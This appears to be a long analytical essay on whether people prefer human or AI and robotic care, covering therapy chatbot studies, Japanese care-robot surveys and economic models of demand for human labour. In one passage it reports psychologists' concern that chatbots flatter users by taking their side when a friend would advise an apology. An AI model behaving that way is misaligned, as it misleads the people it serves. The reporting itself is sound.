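These figures measure adoption, so they don't show that people prefer AI to a therapist. Many users were not choosing between the two. Suppose a woman would pay up to $120 for an hour with a therapist and up to $20 for an hour with a chatbot. The therapist charges $150 and the chatbot is free. She uses the chatbot, although she values an hour with the therapist $100 more. If the therapist's price fell below $100, she would switch.

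For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is having nobody to talk to, at least late at night. Shi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use AI for emotional support mainly because it is available, and that those who do often lack human support. In interviews and surveys, users of AI companions also give fear of judgement as a reason. There is less direct evidence on cost, though a free chatbot is obviously cheaper than a professional.

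Others never make a deliberate choice. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companionship, in which most people had started using a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for something other than companionship. Someone might ask a chatbot to edit a cover letter and end up discussing her fear of unemployment, without ever considering whether to talk to a friend instead.

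A company could test whether users prefer its chatbot to a human therapist by offering some of them a free session with a therapist that same evening. If some stayed with the chatbot, the reason would not be a therapist's fee or a six-month waiting list, which can keep people from seeing a therapist even if they would prefer one. They might still be avoiding judgement, but that is a real reason to prefer a machine.

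Even people who choose a chatbot can dislike its expressions of sympathy. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a small study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one user found its imitation of empathy annoying and another objected that it was not a real person. Others found it kind even though they knew it was automated. A therapy chatbot might work better if each user could choose how much sympathy it expresses.

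### Whether chatbots replace people

Talking to AI adds to the support people get if they do it only when nobody else is available, but it may leave them with less if they stop calling friends. In Shi and colleagues' 28-day trial, the share of participants who would choose to discuss personal issues with a human fell from 82% to 77% as the share who would choose AI rose.

The share of people who preferred a human fell most among those assigned to discuss personal topics, from 83% to 72%. It fell by only 1.5 percentage points among those who discussed impersonal ones. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is reasonable evidence that personal conversations with AI make people less inclined to turn to humans. Shi and colleagues asked only about preferences, so the results don't show whether participants actually saw less of their friends. Most participants still wanted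 a human at the end of the study.

Zhao mentions earlier research linking greater use of AI companions on Character.AI to lower well-being. The companions may have made users unhappier, but unhappy people also have more reason to seek out a companion. Only an experiment that randomly gave or withheld access could separate these two effects.

People may rate a chatbot's support highly even if it doesn't help them. The Association for Psychological Science quotes psychologists Desmond Ong and Mark Thornton, who worry that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Someone who has treated her sister badly may feel better after a chatbot takes her side, and rate it highly, when a friend would have told her to apologise. Ong adds that support between people builds a relationship that both can rely on later. He prefers designs such as ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults that prompts them to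 contact family and friends.

### A trial of an AI therapist

Researchers at Dartmouth College published the best-known randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations in case a participant was in danger.

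Among participants with depression, average symptom scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting group. People often improve with time, or seek help when they feel at their worst, so only about 3.5 of the 6.1 points are due to Therabot. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with the chatbot than without it. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with a therapist.

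This is good evidence that a well-designed chatbot can be better than waiting. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist, so it doesn't show whether Therabot is as good. It also doesn't show which one patients would choose. To answer both questions, researchers would need to add one group that receives human therapy and another that can choose either, with no difference in cost or waiting time.

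### Laws on AI therapy

Some US states have limited the choice by law. The Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year that forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

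The Association for Psychological Science mentions US legislation introduced in 2026 that would put parents in charge of how children and teenagers interact with chatbots.

The Illinois law restricts what companies may offer as therapy, but someone in Chicago can still tell a general chatbot about her divorce every night. Official figures could therefore show almost no AI therapy in the state while many people use AI for much the same purpose. Researchers could study what people did after losing access to a therapy app. If most of them switched to a general chatbot rather than a human therapist, the law would have changed which AI they use without giving them more human care.

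## Robots and AI in hands-on care

A chatbot can listen to someone's problems, but it can't do the physical work that makes up much of elder care, nursing and childcare, such as helping someone out of bed. The people who need this care are frail, ill or very young, and a machine that does it badly can injure them.

The person who receives the care also has less say than a shopper or a taxi passenger. A daughter may choose her father's nursing home, an insurer may pay for it, and a manager decides what equipment to buy. A resident with advanced dementia may not be able to explain what she wants. The number of robots in care homes therefore mostly measures adoption rather than residents' preferences.

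Japan offers the most evidence, because its government has subsidised care robots for more than a decade and regularly counts them. The official definition of a care robot is broad enough to include sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, as well as machines that lift people.

### How a lifting device reaches a resident

Japan's government influences which care devices get developed. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), two ministries decide which types of care technology qualify for public money, and a public agency pays up to 100 million yen a year towards each development project. When a care home buys a device, a regional fund covers up to 300,000 yen, or up to a million yen if the device helps with lifting or bathing.

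The home's managers usually start the purchase. In a health ministry survey from late 2025 (*介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業*, 厚生労働省, 2026), 68% of providers using lifting or mobility devices said a manager had proposed them. Care staff had proposed them in 49% of cases, a subsidy had played a part in 44%, and a maker's sales pitch had in 21%. Providers could give several answers, but the listed options did not include a request from a resident or family, and fewer than 2% chose "other".

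Residents have limited power to influence these purchases by choosing a different home. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* that public insurance sets the same prices for every nursing home it covers, so a home can't charge more for care by people or offer a discount for care by robots. The homes where most residents stay for the rest of their lives are also about 97% full.

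If ten residents leave a 100-bed home because they dislike its new lifting device, and ten people from the waiting list replace them at the same regulated price, the home loses almost no income. A restaurant that drove away a tenth of its customers would lose a noticeable amount.

A resident can also refuse the device at the bedside and ask two carers to lift her instead. Her refusal would be a revealed preference, although she might only be afraid of falling. The ministry's survey did not count refusals, so it can't show how common they are.

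Regulators limit how far a home can replace its staff. Nursing homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, although most have far more. The government now lets some other residential homes operate with fewer staff if they use technology well, but the health ministry knew of only 27 that had registered to do so by January 2026. Of the homes that hadn't registered, 38% said they weren't considering such low staffing.

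### What care homes bought and what they kept

The table gives the ministry's results. The adoption column covers 2,565 residential and overnight services, while the other columns cover care providers of all types that had bought the device.

| Device for | Residential services that had adopted it | Average price per device | Adopters that no longer use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 254,000 yen | 1.8% |
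| Bathing | 26.2% | 3,318,000 yen | 2.7% |
| Lifting and transfer | 15.8% | 570,000 yen | 18.7% |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 518,000 yen | 11.8% |
| Conversation | 2.9% | 394,000 yen | 18.8% |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 418,000 yen | 12.8% |

Only 35% of the providers contacted took part, and those interested in technology may have been more likely to reply. Actu Alt Plus reports that a separate survey by the Care Work Foundation found that 66.7% of residential facilities used bed sensors daily and 9.1% used lifting aids daily. The ministry's 15.8% for lifting aids falls to roughly 10%, close to the foundation's figure, if we count only homes that use their devices almost every day. The two surveys differ more on monitoring, possibly because they define the devices and facilities differently.

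Monitoring devices have spread much faster than conversation devices. In 2017, according to Eggleston and colleagues, 14.9% of nursing homes had monitoring robots and 2.8% had communication robots. The earlier and later samples aren't identical, but the use of conversation devices has evidently grown little in eight years.

Price explains only part of this pattern. Bathing equipment costs about 13 times as much as a sensor, yet it is the second most common type and few buyers give it up. It includes some hoists that most people wouldn't call robots. Lifting devices cost about a sixth as much as bathing equipment, but nearly one in five buyers has stopped using them.

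Set-up time is a likely reason. Suppose two carers need two minutes to move a resident by hand, or four staff-minutes. One carer with a machine needs three minutes for the move and three more to fetch and fit the machine. Using the machine then takes two extra staff-minutes per move, or 80 over 40 moves, though it may protect the carers' backs. If the machine stayed beside the bed, it would save one staff-minute per move.

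Simpler equipment can avoid this problem. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* cites a survey of 311 facilities in which 52.1% had sliding boards, which let staff slide a resident across instead of lifting her, and 2.7% had robotic suits for carers to wear. Carers and facility staff make similar complaints about toileting machines. In focus groups with 73 of them, described in *Comparison of the Physical Care Burden on Formal Caregivers*, 42% said the machines added to their work and were hard to use.

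Providers that had none of the listed devices gave the health ministry mostly practical reasons. The purchase price was a problem for 68% and running costs for 49%, while 36% mentioned the training and changes in working practice a device would require. Only 8% said they were reluctant to use the technology, so distaste for machines does not seem to be the main obstacle. The answers came from managers, however, and don't show how residents felt.

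Bed sensors need little attention from staff until they sound an alarm, and they can replace some routine checks. Of the providers using monitoring devices, 40% had replaced scheduled night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% had made rounds less frequent. Only 3% had reduced the number of staff on duty at night. Residents who used to wake whenever a carer opened the door may welcome fewer visits, though those who lie awake and lonely may miss them.

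### Official hopes for care robots

Japan's 2015 robot strategy, published by the Cabinet Secretariat, aimed to reduce carers' back injuries and to build a domestic care-robot market worth 50 billion yen by 2020. Lincoln Daily News reported that worldwide sales of robots for nursing care and disabled people came to $19.2 million in 2016, or about 2 billion yen. Even if all those sales had been in Japan, the market would have had to grow about 25-fold in four years to reach the target.

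Eggleston and colleagues note that the strategy aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots in providing care from 60% to 80%. The Irish Times later ran a headline saying that robots would care for 80% of older people by 2020. The newspaper seems to have turned a target for how many people would want to use robots into a prediction of how many would be cared for by them.

The Japanese government still has ambitious plans for robots, including a plan for 10 million by 2040, some of them in nursing (Udinmwen, 2026, *Noetra powers Japan's ambitious march toward a robot workforce*). Such plans respond to a shortage of care workers, but robots do not always save labour. *AI is coming for our ageing parents, ready or not* (The Star, 2026) describes a care home where the humanoid robot Pepper led an exercise class while a human handler did the same movements beside it. The column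 also cites James Wright, whose fieldwork in Japan found that robots sometimes made more work for staff.

Robots that can lift people without a carer's help are still at an early stage. *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, November 2026) reported that a robot called AIREC had moved a dummy from a bed to a wheelchair unaided. The dummy weighed 15 kilograms, and its loosely secured wrists and knees made it easier to handle. AIREC's shoulders aren't yet strong enough to lift a person over about 50 kilograms. A frightened resident who grabs the bed rail would also be much harder to move than the dummy.

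Some developers are starting with chores rather than hands-on care. *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, 2026) describes a robot in Japan that shakes out T-shirts and spreads them flat, part of an effort to give robots the jobs that care staff don't have to do themselves. A resident who values human contact has no reason to object to a robot that does the laundry, especially if it gives her carer more time to sit with her.

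### Whether robots replace care workers

Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies to estimate how robots affect staffing in Japanese nursing homes. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would not show this, because a well-managed home may both buy robots and keep its staff, while a home that can't find workers may buy robots for that reason. Japan's prefectures, or regional governments, planned to subsidise different numbers of robots per nursing home. The method works if those plans affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots.

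The method scales up the difference in staffing between prefectures. Suppose a generous subsidy raises robot ownership by 10 percentage points, and homes in prefectures with generous subsidies have 2.8% more care workers. The estimated effect of owning a robot is then 2.8% divided by 0.10, or 28%. But if something else about those prefectures raised staffing by 1%, it would add 10 percentage points to the estimate.

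In 2017 data on 857 nursing homes, this method gave estimates of 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. The simpler comparison had found only 3% to 8% more staff. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase would be about 12 more. It is hard to believe that a home would hire that many people because it had bought bed sensors or a lifting machine. The prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar on the characteristics the researchers checked, but they may have differed in other ways.

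The data also count people rather than hours. All of the increase was among workers on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. The estimates for regular employees were negative but could be due to chance. A home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have added staff without providing any more care.

The finding on retention is more plausible. Homes with robots were less likely to see keeping staff as a problem, which makes sense if robots spare carers some heavy lifting or worry. In a separate survey, more than 85% of managers agreed that lifting robots reduced workers' physical burden. This is compatible with homes often abandoning these devices, since a robot can reduce physical strain and still take too long to use.

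The study's main results concern staffing, retention and revenue, though Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* also presents it as evidence about quality. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) provides better evidence on quality, using surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022. Homes that adopted more robots used physical restraints less and had fewer bed sores. A Cato Institute research brief on the study adds that mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more on their own.

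The staffing estimate in that study was also much smaller. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or roughly 1.2 people. Homes chose whether to buy robots, and the pandemic began between the two surveys, so neither the staffing nor the quality results prove that robots caused the differences. The results are still some evidence that care homes have not used robots mainly to cut jobs.

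Lee and colleagues also found that carers shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* describes earlier research with a similar result. Carers who used lifting equipment for a long time spoke to residents more, and carers and residents both smiled more often. If this happens widely, a resident who values human attention could reasonably prefer a home with more robots.

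### Robot pets and talking companions

A lifting machine takes over part of a carer's physical work, while a companion device is meant to provide some of the attention a carer would give. The best known companion device is Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it.

Wendy Moyle and colleagues published one of the largest trials of Paro in 2017. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. Residents in one group spent 15 minutes alone with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. A second group had the seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third received usual care.

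Video recordings showed that residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. Residents with Paro also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, but a standard questionnaire found no difference in agitation between the groups. Paro did better than the switched-off seal only on engagement, so a soft toy may provide much of the benefit for far less money.

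The trial had no group in which a person sat with the resident for the same 15 minutes, so it can't show whether Paro is a good substitute for human company or which one residents would choose.

*Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a review of 69 studies, found that 27 relied on researchers, staff or relatives to run the sessions with the robot, so any improvement in those studies could have come from the helper's attention. Of five studies that compared sessions with more and less help from staff, two found better results with less help and three with more, so the robot's own contribution remains unclear. Some staff also found that operating the robots added to their workload.

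There is less independent evidence on ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults. New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives the device to older people for free, reported in 2023 that loneliness had fallen by 95% among its users. That figure was calculated without a comparison group and left out people who had declined the device. The agency and ElliQ's maker also reported more than 30 interactions a day, which suggests that many users found it useful or entertaining. But even a request for the weather counts as an interaction, and because the device was free, its use doesn't show what people would pay for it.

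Sales figures are also poor evidence of continued use. Lincoln Daily News reported in 2018 that about 400 Danish homes for older people used Paro, without saying how often. Japan's official survey is better evidence, and it shows that 19% of the providers that had bought conversation devices no longer used them. The providers that kept using them may value them, but few others have adopted them.

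Japanese care providers more often turn to cheaper human help. In the health ministry's survey, 39% of providers employed care assistants, who mostly clean and make beds. Of those providers, 44% listed talking with residents as one of the assistants' main duties. One facility said its assistants had more time with residents than its regular staff did. The assistants may be giving lonely residents the company that makers of conversation robots hoped to provide.

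### What older people say they would choose

Cowen (2026), in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*, reports a survey experiment by Bertrand Achou and colleagues in which 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 each chose between two otherwise identical nursing homes. Humans provided all the care in one home, while in the other, robots and digital technology provided a substantial share of one type of care: communication, monitoring or help with moving.

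Sixty-five percent of respondents chose the home with robots. In the logit model, that gives d = −0.62, so the typical respondent had a negative human premium. On average, respondents would pay 8% more than the usual fee for the home with robots. Schmidt and Bijmolt's average correction for hypothetical answers would reduce that to about 6.6%. The homes covered by public insurance couldn't collect the extra money.

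The choice was hypothetical, and most respondents were probably years away from needing a nursing home. They also never had to give up human care entirely, because robots would provide only one type of care and people would provide the rest. Some respondents may have expected the robots to give staff more time with residents. The result is good evidence that older Japanese people accept robots as part of a care home, but it doesn't show that they would accept a home without human carers.

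In the survey, acceptance was highest for help with moving, lower for monitoring and lowest for communication. Care homes bought far more monitoring devices than mobility devices, which suggests that price and ease of use influenced their purchases more than residents' wishes did. Communication devices were also near the bottom in purchases.

An older poll by the care company Orix Living found even wider acceptance. Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Over 80% of Japanese positive about robotic nursing care* reports that 84.3% of 1,238 people aged 40 or over were ready to receive care from robots or wanted to. That figure combines people who would welcome a robot with people who would put up with one. Orix Living concluded that people feel a psychological burden when other people care for them.

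That explanation is plausible, although the reported figures don't test it. A woman who needs the toilet for the fourth time in a night may feel guilty about ringing for a tired carer again. A machine would spare her that guilt, and perhaps the shame of having someone clean her. In the model, both feelings lower d, as embarrassment does.

But guilt about troubling a carer depends partly on how busy the carer is. The same woman might happily ring for help in a home with plenty of staff. Researchers could tell a random half of residents that the carers have time to spare, then ask all the residents to choose between a carer and a machine. If the residents who were told this were much more likely to choose the carer, the demand for machines would partly reflect a shortage of carers.

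Smarr and colleagues' interviews about shaving and dressing suggested that people may also be less willing to accept a machine for intimate care. Achou and colleagues' 65% may not apply to washing or toileting, because their three types of care did not single out those tasks. About a quarter of Japanese care homes already have bathing equipment, and they could collect evidence at little cost by recording whether residents choose it or a carer when both are available at the same time.

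Monitoring involves less physical intimacy but can intrude on privacy, particularly if it uses a camera. Someone who would accept a sensor under the mattress might still refuse a camera in the bathroom. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that many people in Japan are open to having care robots in their own homes if they can trust the robots and their privacy and safety are protected.

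### Childcare

Researchers do not seem to have observed parents making a real choice between a human carer and a machine that could do the same job, probably mainly because no such machine is on sale. A robot would have to feed, change and comfort a toddler, and stop her from climbing furniture, without an adult in the room.

Parents use machines for parts of childcare, but those choices are hard to interpret. A camera lets a father watch a sleeping baby from the kitchen, and a cartoon can occupy a four-year-old while he cooks. In both cases, the machine saves the father time rather than replacing a nanny he would otherwise pay. A young child also has little say in who looks after her, so even a good record of parents' purchases would show only what the parents want.

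## Whether demand for human service grows with income

Few families can afford a full-time nanny. If AI made most families much richer, more of them might hire one, even if a robot could mind the children for less. Some economists expect a similar shift across the economy. Machines would make most things cheap, people would spend the savings on human service, and workers who lost their jobs to AI would find new ones providing it.

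Whether demand for human service grows with income depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by one percent. Suppose a household earning $100,000 spends $10,000 on human service, and its income then doubles.

| Income elasticity | New spending on human service | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $14,100 | 7.1% |
| 1 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $28,300 | 14.1% |

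Economists call something a *normal good* if its elasticity is above zero and a *luxury* if it is above one. Spending on human service grows in every row of the table, but its share of income grows only when it is a luxury. So evidence that rich people buy more human service is not enough to show that it could employ a growing share of the workforce.

The economists in this debate also make claims about different things, including jobs, wages and the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, land and other capital. Average pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose workers receive $60 billion of an economy's $100 billion income. If AI raised total income to $1,000 billion and the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, workers would receive $100 billion. With the same number of workers, average pay would be two-thirds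 higher.

### Musicians after the player piano

Ozimek opens his EIG essay on jobs with the example of musicians. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which needs no skilled pianist, in 1895. Recordings of the best performers in history now cost almost nothing. Yet bars still pay bad bands to play, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

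Ozimek concludes that listeners value a human performance for its own sake. He adds that the human touch appears to be a normal good, because higher earners choose restaurants with more attentive service. He admits that evidence is hard to find. If AI makes the country richer and the government redistributes some of the gains, he expects demand for human service to surge and create jobs that replace some of those lost.

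The number of musicians is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commented below the essay that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. By those figures, there are only a little over half as many musicians per person, although Americans are far richer. The total also includes people who write and record music, and recording made their work more valuable. A night at a bar also offers company and dancing, which a recording at home does not.

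Ozimek accepts that automation can replace human service. He points out that cinema musicians lost their work to sound films, and that factories make most furniture even though craft fairs survive. He also accepts that competition from AI could push the value of some people's work below the lowest wage they would take, and proposes a wage subsidy in response. He argues that some demand for human work will remain, which a subsidy could then increase, but this doesn't imply that wages would hold up without one.

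### Imas's relational sector

Imas makes a more ambitious argument. He uses the term *relational sector* for the part of the economy in which a person's involvement is part of what the customer values. He includes nursing, therapy, teaching, childcare, hospitality and crafts. His argument has four premises:

1. AI makes ordinary goods cheap, so people's incomes buy more.
2. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards things with a high income elasticity.
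3. Relational goods have a high income elasticity, partly because people want things that others want and can't have. They can always compare themselves with someone else, so this desire is hard to satisfy.
4. Machines can't fully replace people in this sector, because the human involvement is part of the value.

If all four hold, spending and jobs move to the relational sector, much as they moved out of agriculture. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because farming became so productive that people needed to spend only a small part of their income on food.

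Imas's conclusion is about where people spend and work. He accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that it will stay well above zero. He also limits the argument to rich countries, since poorer ones that make goods for export could lose their main source of income.

He supports the link with income using a 2022 US government survey, in which the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth. The ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. These categories therefore take a larger share of spending in rich households than in poor ones, so they look like luxuries. But parents may pay for a good university mainly to improve their child's job prospects, which is a matter of outcome value.

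### What richer households buy

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018), which combined spending records from 91,894 US households between 1980 and 2015 with production data for several hundred goods and services. It calculated how much of each one's price went to workers anywhere in the supply chain. Part of the price of a restaurant meal, for example, goes to farm workers and lorry drivers as well as the cook.

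Richer households spent a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. Of every $100 they spent, households at the 90th percentile of income paid about $6 to $8 more to workers than households at the 10th percentile did. If this pattern holds as people get richer, growth should raise the share of income that goes to workers.

In practice, the labour share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer explains this with a second force: as equipment gets cheaper, companies use more of it in place of workers. He estimates that they buy enough extra equipment to raise its share of their costs, despite the lower price. Until about 1980, this roughly offset the effect of rising incomes. Equipment prices then began to fall about twice as fast relative to consumer prices, and the labour share declined. If AI makes machines cheaper still, the effect of rising incomes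 would have to be much stronger than it has been since the 1980s to keep the labour share from falling.

Hubmer's results also don't show that rich households prefer people to machines. A household that hires an accountant pays for a lot of labour, but for most of the period no machine could do all of the accountant's work. The same household might switch to an AI that did it equally well. Customers also often don't see the labour in the supply chain, and have no contact with the people who pack their parcels.

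Demand for human service also depends on who receives the extra income. Hubmer found that rising inequality slightly strengthened the effect of income on demand for labour, but contributed at most a tenth as much as rising average income. AI could make income far more concentrated than at any point in his data, and a billionaire can use only a limited number of nurses. Ozimek avoids this problem by assuming redistribution, which he regards as a political challenge rather than an economic one.

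Care is a special case because the people who need the most of it are often old or ill and no longer earning. Their care may depend on what an insurer or a government will pay. Under public insurance, for instance, Japan's nursing homes can't charge extra for human care, even if their residents become richer.

### Why workers moved into services

Imas also relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which studies why employment moved from farms to factories and then to services. The paper separates price effects, where people change what they buy because relative prices change, from income effects, where they do so because they are richer. Using data from 39 countries since the Second World War, it attributes more than 73% of the shifts within countries to income effects. Imas quotes the figure from the 2019 version, which was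 over 75%.

The percentage applies only to the shifts predicted by Comin and colleagues' model. The model accounts for 57% of the variation in service employment relative to manufacturing, and some of that variation is lasting differences between countries. The economist Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally in the United States. In his model, people respond less to prices as the economy grows. When Comin and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated data, Boppart's gave prices four times as much weight. They had generated the data from their own model, so the test shows that the choice of model greatly affects the result, but not that their model describes real economies better.

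A larger problem for Imas is that Comin and colleagues' main analysis divides the economy into only three sectors. For the average US household, they estimate income elasticities of 0.37 for agriculture, 0.83 for manufacturing and 1.20 for services. Services include nursing, but also banking and telecommunications, which customers increasingly use without speaking to anyone. The elasticity for human care could be much higher or lower than 1.20.

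The elasticity also approaches one as services come to take up most of a country's spending. For the Netherlands in 2000, Comin and colleagues put it at 1.04. If it stayed there while Dutch incomes doubled, a services share of 60% would rise to only about 62%. Past growth moved huge numbers of workers into services partly because people started out spending so much on food and manufactured goods. A similar shift towards human care would now have to come largely from other services.

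### Wanting care and wanting rank

Imas's claim that relational goods are luxuries rests partly on experiments about exclusivity. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone.

In newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints after reading how much AI was involved in making them. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. They think people assume that AI work can always be reproduced, even if the seller promises otherwise.

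These figures measure how much people value exclusivity, not how much they value human-made work. They would be the same even if bidders had preferred the AI's prints to begin with. Imas extends the argument to nurses, therapists and childcare workers, whose attention is also scarce. But patients who want a nurse to sit with them don't usually want it more because other patients have no one.

Whether people want human service for the care or for the status affects how many jobs the demand could support. Suppose a patient would pay $30 for a nurse's visit because she values the attention, and another $20 because most people can't have one. If everyone got richer and hired nurses, she would still pay $30 for the attention but not the extra $20. She might then pay for something else that sets her apart, which need not involve a human. To measure the two motives, a hospital could ask patients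 how much they would pay for a nurse's visit, after telling a random half of them that every other patient would get one too. If that half offered much less than the others, status would be a large part of the demand.

Research on art suggests other motives that carry over to care more easily. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many studies in which people rated the same work lower when they believed a machine had made it. The explanations it lists include the effort behind the work, a connection to its maker, and the maker's ability to have experiences, all of which a patient could also want from a nurse.

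But lower ratings don't always lead to lower spending. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. People who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much and work as much to finish it.

Buyers also need to know who made something before they can pay extra for human work. In research described by Columbia Business School, people generally couldn't tell human art from AI art, even when they felt sure they could. The school suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's. The same problem might affect a therapist who works by text message, though not a nurse at the bedside.

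In experiments on tattoos and other goods, published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in 2021, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people preferred human over robotic labour more strongly for products that express something about their owner. The researchers link this to a desire for uniqueness, since people associate human work with one-of-a-kind results. Unlike a tattoo, a wound dressing isn't meant to express anything about the person wearing it. Patients may also want a nurse to treat them as unique, but so that the care suits them.

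*Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) provides more direct evidence on rank, from three preregistered experiments with airline and bank customers. Gold and platinum members reacted worse to customer service chatbots than basic members did, even when the outcome was identical. This was partly because they felt entitled to a human and partly because of uniqueness neglect, the same worry that Longoni and colleagues found among patients.

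High-status customers were more averse to chatbots if they had earned their status through effort or payment than if they had received it by chance, for example in a lottery. Describing the chatbot as "premium", "personalized" or "highly-rated" significantly reduced their aversion. Many of them apparently wanted better treatment than other customers get, and a human agent was the usual sign of it. If they had mainly wanted human contact, these labels should not have helped much. This weakens the idea that rising incomes will protect human service, because companies could sell exclusive automated service instead.

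### How workers could end up with almost all the income

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell asks what would happen to the labour share if machines could do everything people can, and the only work left for humans were work that people want a human to do. Most economists' models of automation imply that the labour share would fall towards zero. Trammell first shows how it could instead rise towards 100%.

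In his example, a person's wellbeing, u, depends on machine-made goods, K, and human service, L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The formula gives much more weight to machine-made goods, which can add up to 10 to someone's wellbeing, than to human service, which can add at most 1. An extra unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^(−K) and an extra unit of human service is worth e^(−L), so each becomes less valuable as she gets more of it.

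In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these extra values, because otherwise people could do better by buying less of one thing and more of the other. Spending is price times quantity, so labour's share of spending is

L × e^(−L) / (L × e^(−L) + K × 10e^(−K))

The supply of human service can't grow much because there is at most one worker per person, so L is fixed at 1. At K = 5, spending on human service is proportional to 1 × 0.368 = 0.368 and spending on machine-made goods to 5 × 0.067 = 0.337. Labour's share of the total is 0.368/0.705, or 52%. The table gives the share for other values of K.

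| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share of spending | Units of machine-made goods that one unit of human service costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

Labour's share falls slightly at first, because people still badly want more machine-made goods. Later, each doubling of those goods cuts the value of another unit by more than half, so total spending on them shrinks. At K = 10, human service provides about 6% of people's wellbeing but accounts for 99% of their spending. People already have nearly all the benefit they can get from machine-made goods, so they bid against each other for human service, which is still scarce.

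Human service is also a luxury in this model. At K = 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average income buys none of it. The average person spends 52% of her income on it, and the share approaches five-sixths as income rises.

### Why Trammell doubts this will happen

Trammell thinks labour's share of income will probably approach zero. He expects the taste for human service to slow the decline but not reverse it. He takes no position on whether wages will rise, and notes that a few star entertainers could keep labour's share up while typical workers' share fell.

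His main objection is that the limit of 10 on what machines can offer won't stay fixed, because people and AI will keep inventing things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, and singers still receive almost none of people's spending.

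He also gives the example of original Coca-Cola, which made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than 20% today. Companies kept inventing new drinks over that time. If they had only made more and more of one rival drink, people would have grown tired of it and bid up the price of Coke.

Replacing the fixed limit with a variable one, N, gives another of Trammell's formulas:

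u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With L at 1 and both K and N at 10, labour gets about 9% of spending. If machines then produce ten times as much and N stays at 10, labour's share rises to 99%. If inventions also raise N to 100, labour's share falls to 1% instead. Its share depends almost entirely on whether new products keep pace with production, which nobody can observe in advance.

Time is another problem, because people have to be present to enjoy human service. Trammell illustrates this with a different formula:

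u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent with human service, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Each extra hour with a human means one less hour with machines. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, she is better off spending no time on human service, even if it is free. When K is 3, this happens once N exceeds about 1.05. Trammell compares this to riders who prefer driverless taxis and would not take a taxi with a driver even if it were free.

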